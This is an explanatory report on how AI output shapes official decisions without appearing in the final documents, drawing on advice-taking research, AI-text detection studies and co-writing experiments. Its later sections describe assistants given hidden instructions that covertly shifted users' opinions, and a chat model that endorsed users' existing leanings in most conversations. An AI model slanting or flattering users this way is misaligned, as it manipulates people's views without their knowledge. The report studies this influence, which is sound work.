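# Hidden AI influence on decisions whose final documents look conventional

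## What it means for AI's role in a decision to be hidden

Courts, agencies, companies and universities put most of their formal decisions in writing. A judge signs an opinion, a council votes on an engineer's report, a hospital board accepts a recommendation, and anyone who later wants to know why the decision was made consults that document. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many of the people who prepare such documents have had access to a large language model, a program that writes text on request. They may ask it for a figure, a summary or a full draft. The finished document can still look like one the same office produced in 2019.

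AI's role in a decision is hidden when someone who relies on the final document, or answers for it, doesn't know that AI output helped shape it, or doesn't know how much. This can happen even when nobody lied and the decision was sound.

### From the AI output to the reader

In a hypothetical case, a city has to close a bridge for repairs, and an analyst in the engineering department must estimate how many weeks the closure will last. She asks a language model, reads its answer and writes a draft. Her department head cuts the draft to a two-page summary, the chief engineer signs it, and the council votes to close the bridge for 48 weeks. A café owner at the far end of the bridge finds the report on the council's website and uses it to decide whether to renew his lease.

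The AI's output goes to the first user, then through drafting, summary and sign-off into the final document, which reaches the downstream reader. The analyst is the first user because she consults the AI directly and uses its output in her own work. The signed report is the final document, the formal basis for the decision. The councillors and the café owner are downstream readers because they rely on the report without having seen the AI's output.

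The first user of AI and the signatory can be the same person, as when a judge queries an AI research tool and then writes the opinion herself. The first user can also be outside the institution. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, link generative AI to a rise in the share of US federal civil cases brought without a lawyer, from a long-run 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, excluding cases brought by prisoners. The growth is in the kinds of cases that rely on formulaic documents. In such a case, AI output may reach the court in a complaint before anyone at the court has used AI.

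An AI draft can pass its first user's review largely unchanged. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. One of three language models then wrote an alternative paragraph from each person's rating, bullet points or full text, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly lightly, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. A separate group of readers then rated the paragraphs without being told about the AI. The study therefore covers most of the steps between an AI draft and a reader who doesn't know about it, but the writers had little at stake. Röttger and colleagues expect that professionals with something to lose might check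 more carefully.

### Who does not know

AI's role can be hidden from four parties, and they are in quite different positions.

The first user knows that she used AI but may not notice its effect on her. In the experiment on political paragraphs, readers rated the AI-assisted versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than the same writers' own words. Most writers had told the researchers that they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they approved text that did so. Lack of awareness is probably only part of the reason, since an explicit warning made no reliable difference to what a later group of writers accepted. Some people may partly notice the shift and accept it in exchange for clearer prose.

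The official who signs a decision may not know that anyone used AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Asked about staff, one judge wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI" (LawSites, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026). Another judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's version were fake, which the judge presumably knows because the clerk mentioned it.

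The body that decides, such as a council, board or panel, usually sees only what the signatory sends it. Its members can ask where a number came from, but that helps only if somebody in the room knows. The person affected has even less information. The café owner has only the published report, and to challenge the closure he has to argue against the report's stated reasons, which may not be the ones that persuaded the analyst.

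People involved in a decision can know different amounts about AI's role in it. An analyst may tell the chief engineer, who sees no reason to tell the council. Or a council may know that staff use an AI tool, because it approved the licence, without any member knowing whether they used it for a particular report.

### How the AI's role drops out of view

Sometimes a person conceals the AI's role, as when the analyst rewrites the model's telltale phrases and tells her department head that she worked out the figure from past projects.

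AI's role can also be hidden in a more mundane way, by omission. Nobody asks about it, the report template has no line for it, and the writer thinks the model is no more worth mentioning than a spreadsheet. It may also be unclear what counts as AI. One judge in the federal survey asked whether text prediction, the feature that guesses the next word of an email, would count.

The information can also get lost before it reaches the council. Suppose the analyst adds a footnote to her draft that reads "initial range from a language model, checked against two earlier closures." The department head has to fit the report on two pages and cuts all the footnotes. Everyone has acted honestly, but the council receives the same report it would have received if the analyst had deliberately hidden the model's role.

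The right remedy depends on how the AI's role came to be hidden. A penalty for false statements may deter an analyst who conceals it, and a question on the template would catch an analyst who never thought to mention it. Neither would fix the missing footnote, which requires a rule on what a summary must carry over from the draft. A reader who has only the final document can't tell which of these happened, or whether any did.

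### What the figure 48 leaves out

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far an outside opinion moves someone, the judge-advisor experiment. The "judge" here is simply the participant who makes the decision, and the "advisor" supplies an opinion; no court is involved. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, describe the steps. The judge first gives a numerical estimate, for instance of the distance between two cities. The researcher then shows the judge the advisor's estimate and invites a revision, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. The advisor can be one person, several people or an algorithm. From the three numbers the researcher computes the weight of advice:

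weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it outright. The weight measures reliance, which is how much the advice changed the judge's decision, whatever the judge says about its source. Averages are typically around 0.3.

In the bridge example, the analyst thinks the repair will take 40 weeks before she consults the model. The model's estimate is 60, and she settles on 48. The weight of advice is (48 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 8/20, which is 0.4. This means she moved 40% of the way from her own estimate to the AI's.

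The council's file contains only the final estimate, 48. Rearranged, the formula is: final estimate = first estimate + weight × (advice − first estimate). The first estimate, the advice and the weight are all unknown, and many combinations of them would produce 48.

| First estimate | AI's advice | Weight of advice | Final estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 48 | She moved part of the way up |
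| 48 | 60 | 0 | 48 | She read the advice and ignored it |
| 30 | 48 | 1 | 48 | She took the AI's figure whole |
| 60 | 40 | 0.6 | 48 | The AI talked her down |

A report with no AI behind it at all would also contain the figure 48.

Saving the chat log does not fully solve this. If the council later learns that the model's answer was 60, it still needs the analyst's first estimate, because the weight would be 0.2 if she started at 45 and 0.5 if she started at 36. Experimenters have that first estimate only because they make participants commit to it before showing them anything. In an office, people often ask the AI first, so there is no earlier estimate and therefore no weight to calculate.

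The formula also misses some kinds of influence. If the analyst's initial estimate had been 60 and the model had also returned 60, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. Her estimate would not have changed, but she might well have dropped the words "at a rough guess" from her draft. Most of what people take from a language model is prose, including which considerations to list and which to leave out, and no equally simple ratio measures that influence.

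### Was AI used, did it matter, and did it do harm?

When people learn of AI use in an official document, they tend to treat three questions as one: whether someone used AI, whether it changed the conclusion, and whether it made the conclusion worse.

In the bridge repair case, using AI, being influenced by it and being made less accurate by it are separate things. If the analyst reads the model's estimate of 60 weeks and stays at her own 40, she used AI but it didn't change her conclusion. If she moves to 48, it did change her conclusion, but whether it made her less accurate depends on how long the repair takes. If the repair takes 50 weeks, the AI cut her error from 10 weeks to 2. If it takes 38, the AI increased her error from 2 weeks to 10. Bailey and colleagues point out that averaging independent, well-meant estimates usually gives a more accurate result than a single one, so never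 changing an estimate doesn't make someone a better forecaster.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. A log or an admission can settle whether someone used AI. Learning whether AI changed the conclusion requires knowing what the person would have concluded without it. Judging whether the result is worse requires an outside standard for a good result.

Even with good data, it is easy to mistake a correlation with AI use for an effect of AI. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. They scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. Among papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, editors rejected 69.6% of those scoring above 70% without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of those scoring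 below 15%. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI score and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Part of the gap may come from differences between authors who use AI heavily and those who don't, and the raw rejection rates can't separate that from AI's effect on a paper.

### How much official and professional text is AI-assisted

The available large-scale figures mainly measure whether AI was used, and mainly in text. The broadest come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled more than 5 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It estimates that in August 2026, 5.8% of pages on .gov domains contained text that AI had written or edited, as did 6.1% on .edu and 29.5% on .com. The researchers ran two detectors and corrected for human text wrongly flagged as AI and for AI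 text the detectors missed. They estimated the false alarms partly from pages dating from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text to find.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used one of the same detectors on English-language pages from the same web archive, but reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for the detector's mistakes. Its latest half-year figures are 0.76% for .gov and 9.35% for .com. The difference in correction probably explains much of the nearly eightfold gap between the two studies' figures for government pages, though their dates and languages also differ somewhat. It would be unwise to quote either figure without its method.

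In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources. These documents are closer to government decisions than web pages are, since a government web page is often just a notice about opening hours. The average share of AI-written text rose from near zero in 2021 to 5% in the American sources (95% confidence interval 1 to 11%) and 7% in the Chinese ones (2 to 12%) by early 2026. The American signal was strongest in an army journal and in news from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Pangram detected none in AI-related documents from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules.

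A detector can overcount some AI text and miss other AI text in the same documents. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 13.7% of the text in United Nations press releases was AI-assisted in the third quarter of 2024. In tests on mixtures with a known AI share of 10%, the method gave an estimate of 13.1%, so the real figure for the press releases may be nearer 11%. The method also misses AI text that a person has edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound.

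At *Organization Science*, most submissions showed some AI writing by February 2026. The detector used there is about as accurate as any available. In an independent test that Gartenberg and colleagues cite, it flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI ones. But it cannot detect AI used for background research or coding.

In some institutions, most AI use may leave no AI text in the final document. In the survey of federal judges, 61.6% said they used at least one AI tool in their work and 30% used AI for legal research, but only 1.8% used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and Jaitley and colleagues caution that judges may not answer with complete candor. If a judge researches a case with AI and then writes the opinion in her own words, a detector has no AI text to find.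 Only 4.5% of the judges said they used AI to "inform decisions," although that seems to be the purpose of legal research.

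## How far people move toward advice from AI and from other people

The analyst in the bridge example moved 40% of the way from her own estimate to the AI's, close to the average in laboratory experiments. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets from judge-advisor studies, with 17,296 participants, and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way toward the advice (a weight of advice of 0.39). The studies predate ChatGPT, and the advisor was usually another person.

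How far judges moved toward advice depended most on how the experimenters described the advisor. Judges moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice (a novice, for example), 37% when it was neutral (another participant, for example), and 48% when the advisor was described as an expert or the average of several earlier participants. The judges' age and gender made no detectable difference.

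People moved hardly any further toward advice from an unknown advisor than toward advice from a bad one. Bailey and colleagues treat the two as equal, although one of their models shows a small difference. They suggest that people are cautious with an unknown advisor because they give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the chance of good advice.

It is still unclear whether the real quality of the advice affects how far people move toward it. Bailey and colleagues write that only perceived accuracy had an effect of its own, but they could score the real accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their results, and they left it out of the combined analysis.

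When judges knew nothing special about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast. The length of a bridge closure is also a forecast, so the analyst may be more open to advice on it than the overall average suggests.

These averages are probably somewhat high. Studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowers the figure for high-quality advisors from 48% to 41%. Researchers also tend to count a move away from the advice as zero, which removes the negative values from the average.

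Taking advice in a laboratory also differs from taking it in an organization. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) compared experiments with field research in organizations in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. In a typical experiment, a student or layperson gets an unsolicited opinion from an anonymous stranger, decides within minutes and stands to gain or lose a small payment. In an organization, the adviser and the decision-maker often know each other, the decision can take months, and a mistake can ruin someone's reputation.

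### Why people favour their own estimates

Bailey and colleagues compare the 39% with a benchmark of 50%, since the midpoint is the best guess when two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent. The right weight changes when one of the two is better. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use a standard rule for this:

weight on the advice = r / (1 + r), where r = (variance of the judge's own error) / (variance of the advisor's error)

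Variance measures how widely errors spread. If both people are equally accurate, r is 1 and the weight should be 1/2. If the advisor's errors have half the variance of the judge's, r is 2 and the weight should be 2/3. By the same rule, a weight of 0.39 corresponds to an r of about 0.64, so the average judge acts as if the advice were roughly two-thirds as precise as their own estimate. Even the weight for high-quality advisors, 0.48, corresponds to an r of only 0.92.

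Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting, and they disagree about its cause. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) reviews the main explanations.

People discount advice even when they receive it before seeing the question, when they have no estimate of their own. This counts against one possible explanation, anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and don't move far enough from it.

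Another explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. The analyst can list why she thinks the repair will take 40 weeks, but she sees only her colleague's estimate of 60. However, people also discount advice on unfamiliar questions, where they have hardly any reasons of their own, which counts against this explanation. If the explanation is right, people should discount a language model's answer less than a stranger's bare number, because models usually give reasons along with a figure.

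Wang and Du propose that people are too confident in themselves and trust the advisor too little. They showed participants photographs of a glass of coins, asked for an estimate, gave them an advisor's figure and asked again. With no information about the advisor, the average weight on the advice was 0.24. The weight was 0.45 for blurry photographs, which made people less confident, and 0.36 for clear ones. In a third study, it was 0.51 for an expert and 0.20 for a novice. The expert's figures were more accurate and closer to participants' first estimates, but the difference in weight remained after Wang and Du adjusted for that closeness.

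The proposal is plausible, though part of the evidence for it is a bit circular. Participants rated their trust after revising their estimates, and the questions were about whether the advice was accurate, so someone who had just adopted the advice would have found it hard to say no. The overconfidence is also less obvious than Wang and Du suggest, since participants in the first study rated their confidence at 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6.

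### Why an average weight can mislead

An average weight of 0.39 can come from people who rarely move 39% of the way toward the advice. Someone who keeps their own estimate seven times out of ten and fully adopts the advice the other three times has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. Soll and Larrick found a mixture of this kind in 2009, with weights clustering at 0, 0.5 and 1.

Love, Gronau and colleagues dispute how common this is (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024). Over about a hundred rounds, 89 people estimated the balance of blue and orange in a moving display, saw a computer's recommendation and answered again. Moving a fixed share of the way toward the recommendation best described the answers of 77 people in at least one of the two main phases, but of only 36 in both. Clusters at 0 and 1 appeared only after the researchers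 followed the usual practice of rounding values outside that range to the nearer end. Rounding can't explain most of Soll and Larrick's clusters, because few of their values fell outside the range. The feedback after every round may also have helped people settle on a steady rule, and somebody who writes one report a month gets no such feedback.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, has the largest dataset on how far people move toward advice, with more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised between their own view and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But the studies varied a lot, and in some of them people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

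For hidden AI use, how much the weight on advice varies between people matters as much as the average. Suppose ten analysts each ask a model for a figure and give it an average weight of 0.4. If all ten compromise between the model's figure and their own, every report contains a figure that is partly the model's. If four adopt the model's figure and six ignore it, the average is the same, but an audit of two or three reports could easily miss the four that used it.

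### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For years, researchers argued about whether people discount advice more when it comes from a machine than from a person. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Love and colleagues recount that people who had watched the algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in it than others lost in a human who made the same mistake. This became known as algorithm aversion. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* reviews a common explanation, which is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take one error as a sign that the whole system is bad.

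In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion. In their experiments people gave algorithmic advice substantial weight, especially if they weren't experts in the subject. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* surveys the work since then and finds that people's resistance to AI advice varies with the task, their expertise and whether they have seen the system fail.

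More recent experiments suggest that asking whether people prefer advice from a machine is too simple. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants were warier of advice from an algorithm than from a human and took longer to accept it, but they agreed with both equally often.

Experts can give AI advice more weight than the averages found in older studies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved toward an AI's estimates and found an average weight of 0.51. They moved toward the AI's estimates whether this improved their own estimates or made them worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

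Liu and Sinchaisri compared AI and human sources of advice in a single experiment. As part of a university course, 69 participants played a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After making a first forecast, they saw a recommendation described as coming from "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, so the AI sources existed only in the descriptions.

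| Source of the advice | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

People relied most on enterprise AI according to the fitted weights, but most on the human expert according to the average of individual weights. Both measures come from the same forecasts, but the fitted weight gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. If a participant moves 2 units toward advice that is 10 units away, a weight of 0.2, and then 70 units toward advice that is 100 units away, a weight of 0.7, the plain average is 0.45. The fitted weight is (10 × 2 + 100 × 70) / (10² + 100²), or about 0.70.

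The experiment can't rank the three sources because of the wide intervals and the reversal. Everyone also received advice from the sources in the same order, with different tasks for each source, so the order or the tasks could explain any difference between them. People did place considerable weight on all three.

In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's figure. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character one. Over ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw it, and three saw it every time. AI's total influence on an office's reports therefore depends on both how many people consult it and how far it moves them.

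### Rating a source highly and relying on it

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision with no right answer. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some participants discussed the question in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion.

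People rated the AI much higher than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations for both trustworthiness and how convincing the advice was. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. With roughly 140 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of a few pounds.

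Neither AI nor human advice had a clear effect on the average donation, so these results don't show that the two are equally powerful. The advisors also recommended similar amounts, averaging £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans when they named a figure. The AI seems to have adapted to the people it was talking to, since the same model gave away the full £97 in all 20 trials when the researchers asked it to decide directly. It endorsed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of its chats, compared with 47% for human advisors. The AI also explained its recommendations much more often, but people didn't change their donations more as a result.

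Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, found the reverse pattern of ratings. Participants read a legal dilemma, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole, and then an argument for one side from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor". The identically worded argument shifted people's views by a similar amount under either name. In the first study's parole case, an argument in favour raised support by about 5 points out of 100 and an argument against lowered it by about 9. But people generally approved of the AI advisor less, and in a second study they also trusted it less, particularly on moral qualities such as sincerity.

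People liked the AI better in one study and the human better in the other, but in neither study did the preference affect what they decided. This seems to conflict with Wang and Du's finding that trust predicts the weight of advice, but the measures differ. Wang and Du asked whether the advisor's numbers were accurate, while approval and moral trust are about the source itself. A council whose members all say they distrust chatbots could still be influenced by a chatbot's argument.

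### Seeing the AI's answer before forming a view

The analyst had her own figure before she consulted the model, but many people have no answer of their own, partly because software often shows them an AI answer before they have thought about the question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives the example of search engines that put an AI summary at the top of the results. In one of its experiments, participants chose not to commit to an answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%.

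In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge more accurately if they give their own verdict before seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from what they presented as an AI system. In the one case where the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses, 66.2% of participants who gave a verdict before seeing the assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

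But judging first did not protect the final verdict from the AI's error. Once the first group had seen the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, 43.2% were correct, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. A second experiment with 260 people and clearer cases had the same outcome, with about 30% of each group getting all three misleading cases right while they could see the AI's assessment.

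Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict. Of the 74 in the first experiment who had judged for themselves first, 10 ended up with the AI's answer and 32 with the correct one. The remaining 32 must have chosen a "medium" probability of guilt, the only other option. The bad advice seems to have made many of them doubtful without persuading them, and in a written decision that doubt would look like ordinary caution.

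Officials may follow software's advice more often than participants in experiments do. Agudo and colleagues cite figures from Catalonia, where software called RisCanvi rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending and a prison official then confirms or changes the rating. Officials change it only 3.2% of the time. It isn't clear why the experiments produced so much less agreement.

A newer trial with doctors had more favourable results for seeing the AI's analysis first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, compared with 82% for those who wrote their own answers first and then revised them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about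 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient.

The two results are compatible. Agudo and colleagues' main finding is about cases where the AI was wrong, while the medical AI alone scored about as well as the doctors did with its help. If a system is usually right, seeing its answer first will help more often than it hurts. Its rare errors are still a problem, and someone who sees the answer first has no earlier view of their own to check it against.

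The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when she had entered them first, but only 3% of the time when it worked without them. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. The argument for giving advice half the weight assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the doctor's, which was not true here.

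Some evidence suggests that people who answer before seeing an AI's recommendation tend to keep their answers. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, one set of 70 answers involved a wrong AI recommendation. Participants gave 58 of these answers before the recommendation appeared and changed only three of them. They gave the other 12 after it appeared, and half of those were wrong. But participants chose when to answer, so those who waited may have been less certain to begin with. Early answers may also have held up better here than in the study by Agudo and colleagues because participants could leave their first answer alone, whereas Agudo and colleagues made everyone respond to the AI's assessment.

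People who read a report are nearly always in a weaker position to judge its figures than the person who wrote it. Even if the analyst had her own estimate of 40 weeks before she asked the model, the councillors see the report's figure of 48 before they have made any estimate.

### What happens when the description of the source changes

If the description of an advisor affects how much weight people give the advice, removing or replacing that description can change their decision. Suppose someone thinks the bridge repair will last 40 weeks and receives advice of 60. Based on Bailey and colleagues' averages, their final estimate would be 49.6 weeks if the advice appears to come from an expert, 47.4 if they know nothing about the advisor, and 46.4 if it appears to come from a novice. Removing "expert" would therefore lower the estimate by about two weeks, removing "novice" would raise it by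 one, and replacing "novice" with "expert" would raise it by more than three.

Whether hiding an AI source raises or lowers reliance therefore depends on how the reader would have treated the advice if the source had been disclosed. Replacing the AI's name with an engineer's should give a figure more weight for a reader who ranks chatbots with novices, and less for one who trusts the city's AI system more than its engineers. It may make no difference to people like Aydin and Malle's participants, who were equally persuaded under either name. The experiments don't support a general claim that hidden AI advice is either more or less influential than disclosed AI advice.

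Readers may also guess who or what produced the advice when they aren't told or don't believe what they're told. Maier and colleagues truthfully told participants in one group that they were chatting with a human, and only 64% believed it. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material without knowing whether a junior colleague or an AI had prepared it. They identified the source correctly in 26.8% of cases, got it wrong in 24.9% and were unsure about the rest. A reader who guesses wrong could discount an engineer's work because they think it came from a chatbot, or give a chatbot's figure the weight they usually reserve for an engineer's.

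## How AI drafts change the views of the people who use them

People in a judge-advisor experiment know when they are getting advice, and can work out afterwards how far it moved them. Someone who writes with an AI assistant may not be able to tell. If the analyst opens a blank report and the software keeps finishing her sentences, its suggestions become part of her own text, and she may come to sincerely hold an opinion she wouldn't otherwise have reached. If she hasn't noticed this, she can't disclose it, even when the council asks her directly and she answers honestly.

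### Writing with a biased assistant

Researchers have tested whether AI drafts change their users' views by giving people assistants with a deliberate slant. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested the next words when they paused for about a second and a half, and they could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant, which ran on GPT-3, argue for social media with one group and against it with the other.

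People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as people who wrote alone. Their own opinions also shifted, but by less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was about 0.5 standard deviations in the text and 0.2 in the survey. An official's AI-assisted report could therefore lean further towards the AI's position than the official does.

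The shift in the text was largest among people who took less than 160 seconds, so part of it came from people accepting suggestions to finish quickly. But the shift also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on the task, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

The 2023 experiment had no record of people's views before they wrote, and it couldn't separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading new arguments. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both problems in a March 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. The paper's two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

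In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. A third group had no assistant but read the AI's arguments as a static list before writing. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics to disguise the purpose.

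On a five-point scale, the people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. That is about the average shift if half of them had moved one step, for instance from "not sure" to the next answer, and the other half hadn't moved. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the static list, which suggests that new information doesn't fully explain the shift. However, people saw the list before writing and the suggestions while writing, when they may have paid more attention, so timing could explain part of the difference.

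Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words. This is hard to explain by the kind of person who refuses suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accepted none probably started further from the AI's position.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-4, which had a liberal or conservative slant depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant typing "In my view," and the assistant continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual punishment.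 The opinions of participants who received suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the opinions of those who wrote alone didn't change. This is probably the strongest evidence of the effect, because many people already have a settled view on the death penalty.

### From having ideas to judging them

Neither experiment was designed to explain why opinions shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or think of the AI's arguments more readily. The last explanation best fits the participants who accepted none of the AI's suggestions.

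Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process in *Reactive Writers*. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a biased assistant, then played back each session and asked what the person had been thinking at each point. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so in their statistics they examined the earlier data more closely but did not replicate the experiment.

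Without AI, a writer usually starts by searching her memory for an experience, a fact or an argument. The assistant interrupts that search because it suggests text when she pauses typing, and people pause to think. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The writer then decides whether she agrees with the suggestion. Many participants accepted anything that didn't contradict what they planned to say. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of suggestions critical of it because they "weren't wrong." Some took the polished prose as a sign of expertise, and two eventually began accepting sentences without reading them to the end.

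After accepting a suggestion, participants swapped words but usually kept the underlying claim. One deleted "overall" from a sentence that said social media was good for society overall, and left the rest. Participants also added examples from their own lives, which tied the AI's idea to their own experience.

Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. The writer asks whether she agrees with the sentence on the screen instead of what she thinks about the subject. Even a rejected suggestion can set the topic, as when two participants disagreed with the assistant and wrote counterarguments.

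The logs fit this account. On average, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% faster, presumably because they spent time reading and judging suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, multiplied the odds of writing about that topic by 3.97. If one person in five would have mentioned loneliness without a suggestion, an increase of that size would raise the share to about one in two. The odds still rose by a factor of 1.65 when counting only the words people typed themselves.

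Those odds probably overstate the effect, because the assistant continues whatever the person is typing. Someone who has already started writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal. Comparing the groups randomly assigned to each assistant gives better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

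In the bridge example, the model might suggest that bad weather, late steel deliveries and traffic management could delay the repair. The analyst agrees with each point and adds a local example. Nothing in her report is false, but she may never think of the nesting birds that stopped work on the last bridge for a month. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on both autocomplete papers, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Doing the same would also give the analyst a record of her first view.

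### What writers notice and remember

About three-quarters of the people who used the biased assistants in the 2026 experiments called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced," and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people noticed a slant when the assistant shared their opinion, compared with 30% when it didn't. Writers have little reason to look for bias in an assistant that agrees with them.

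The interviews suggest that people feel uninfluenced because they can reject or edit any suggestion. Participants took this to mean that they were in control. They did control which suggestions stayed in the text, but not which ideas the assistant offered.

Some of the people who denied any influence were probably right. A rise from 35% to 45% could occur if one person in ten changed their answer and nobody else did. Comparing the group with people who wrote alone shows that the group's answers shifted overall, but not which individuals changed theirs. The individuals can't tell whether they were among those who changed, either.

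People may also misremember their earlier opinions. At the end of the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought of social media before taking part. Participants had been randomly assigned to an assistant, so the groups should have given similar answers, but their answers differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant they had used. Their memories of their earlier opinions had apparently shifted slightly in the same direction as their current opinions. Someone who compares her current opinion with such a memory will underestimate how much her opinion has changed.

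In the second 2026 experiment, telling some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards did not measurably reduce the shift in either group's views. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. But with 1,097 people spread over several groups and four topics, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

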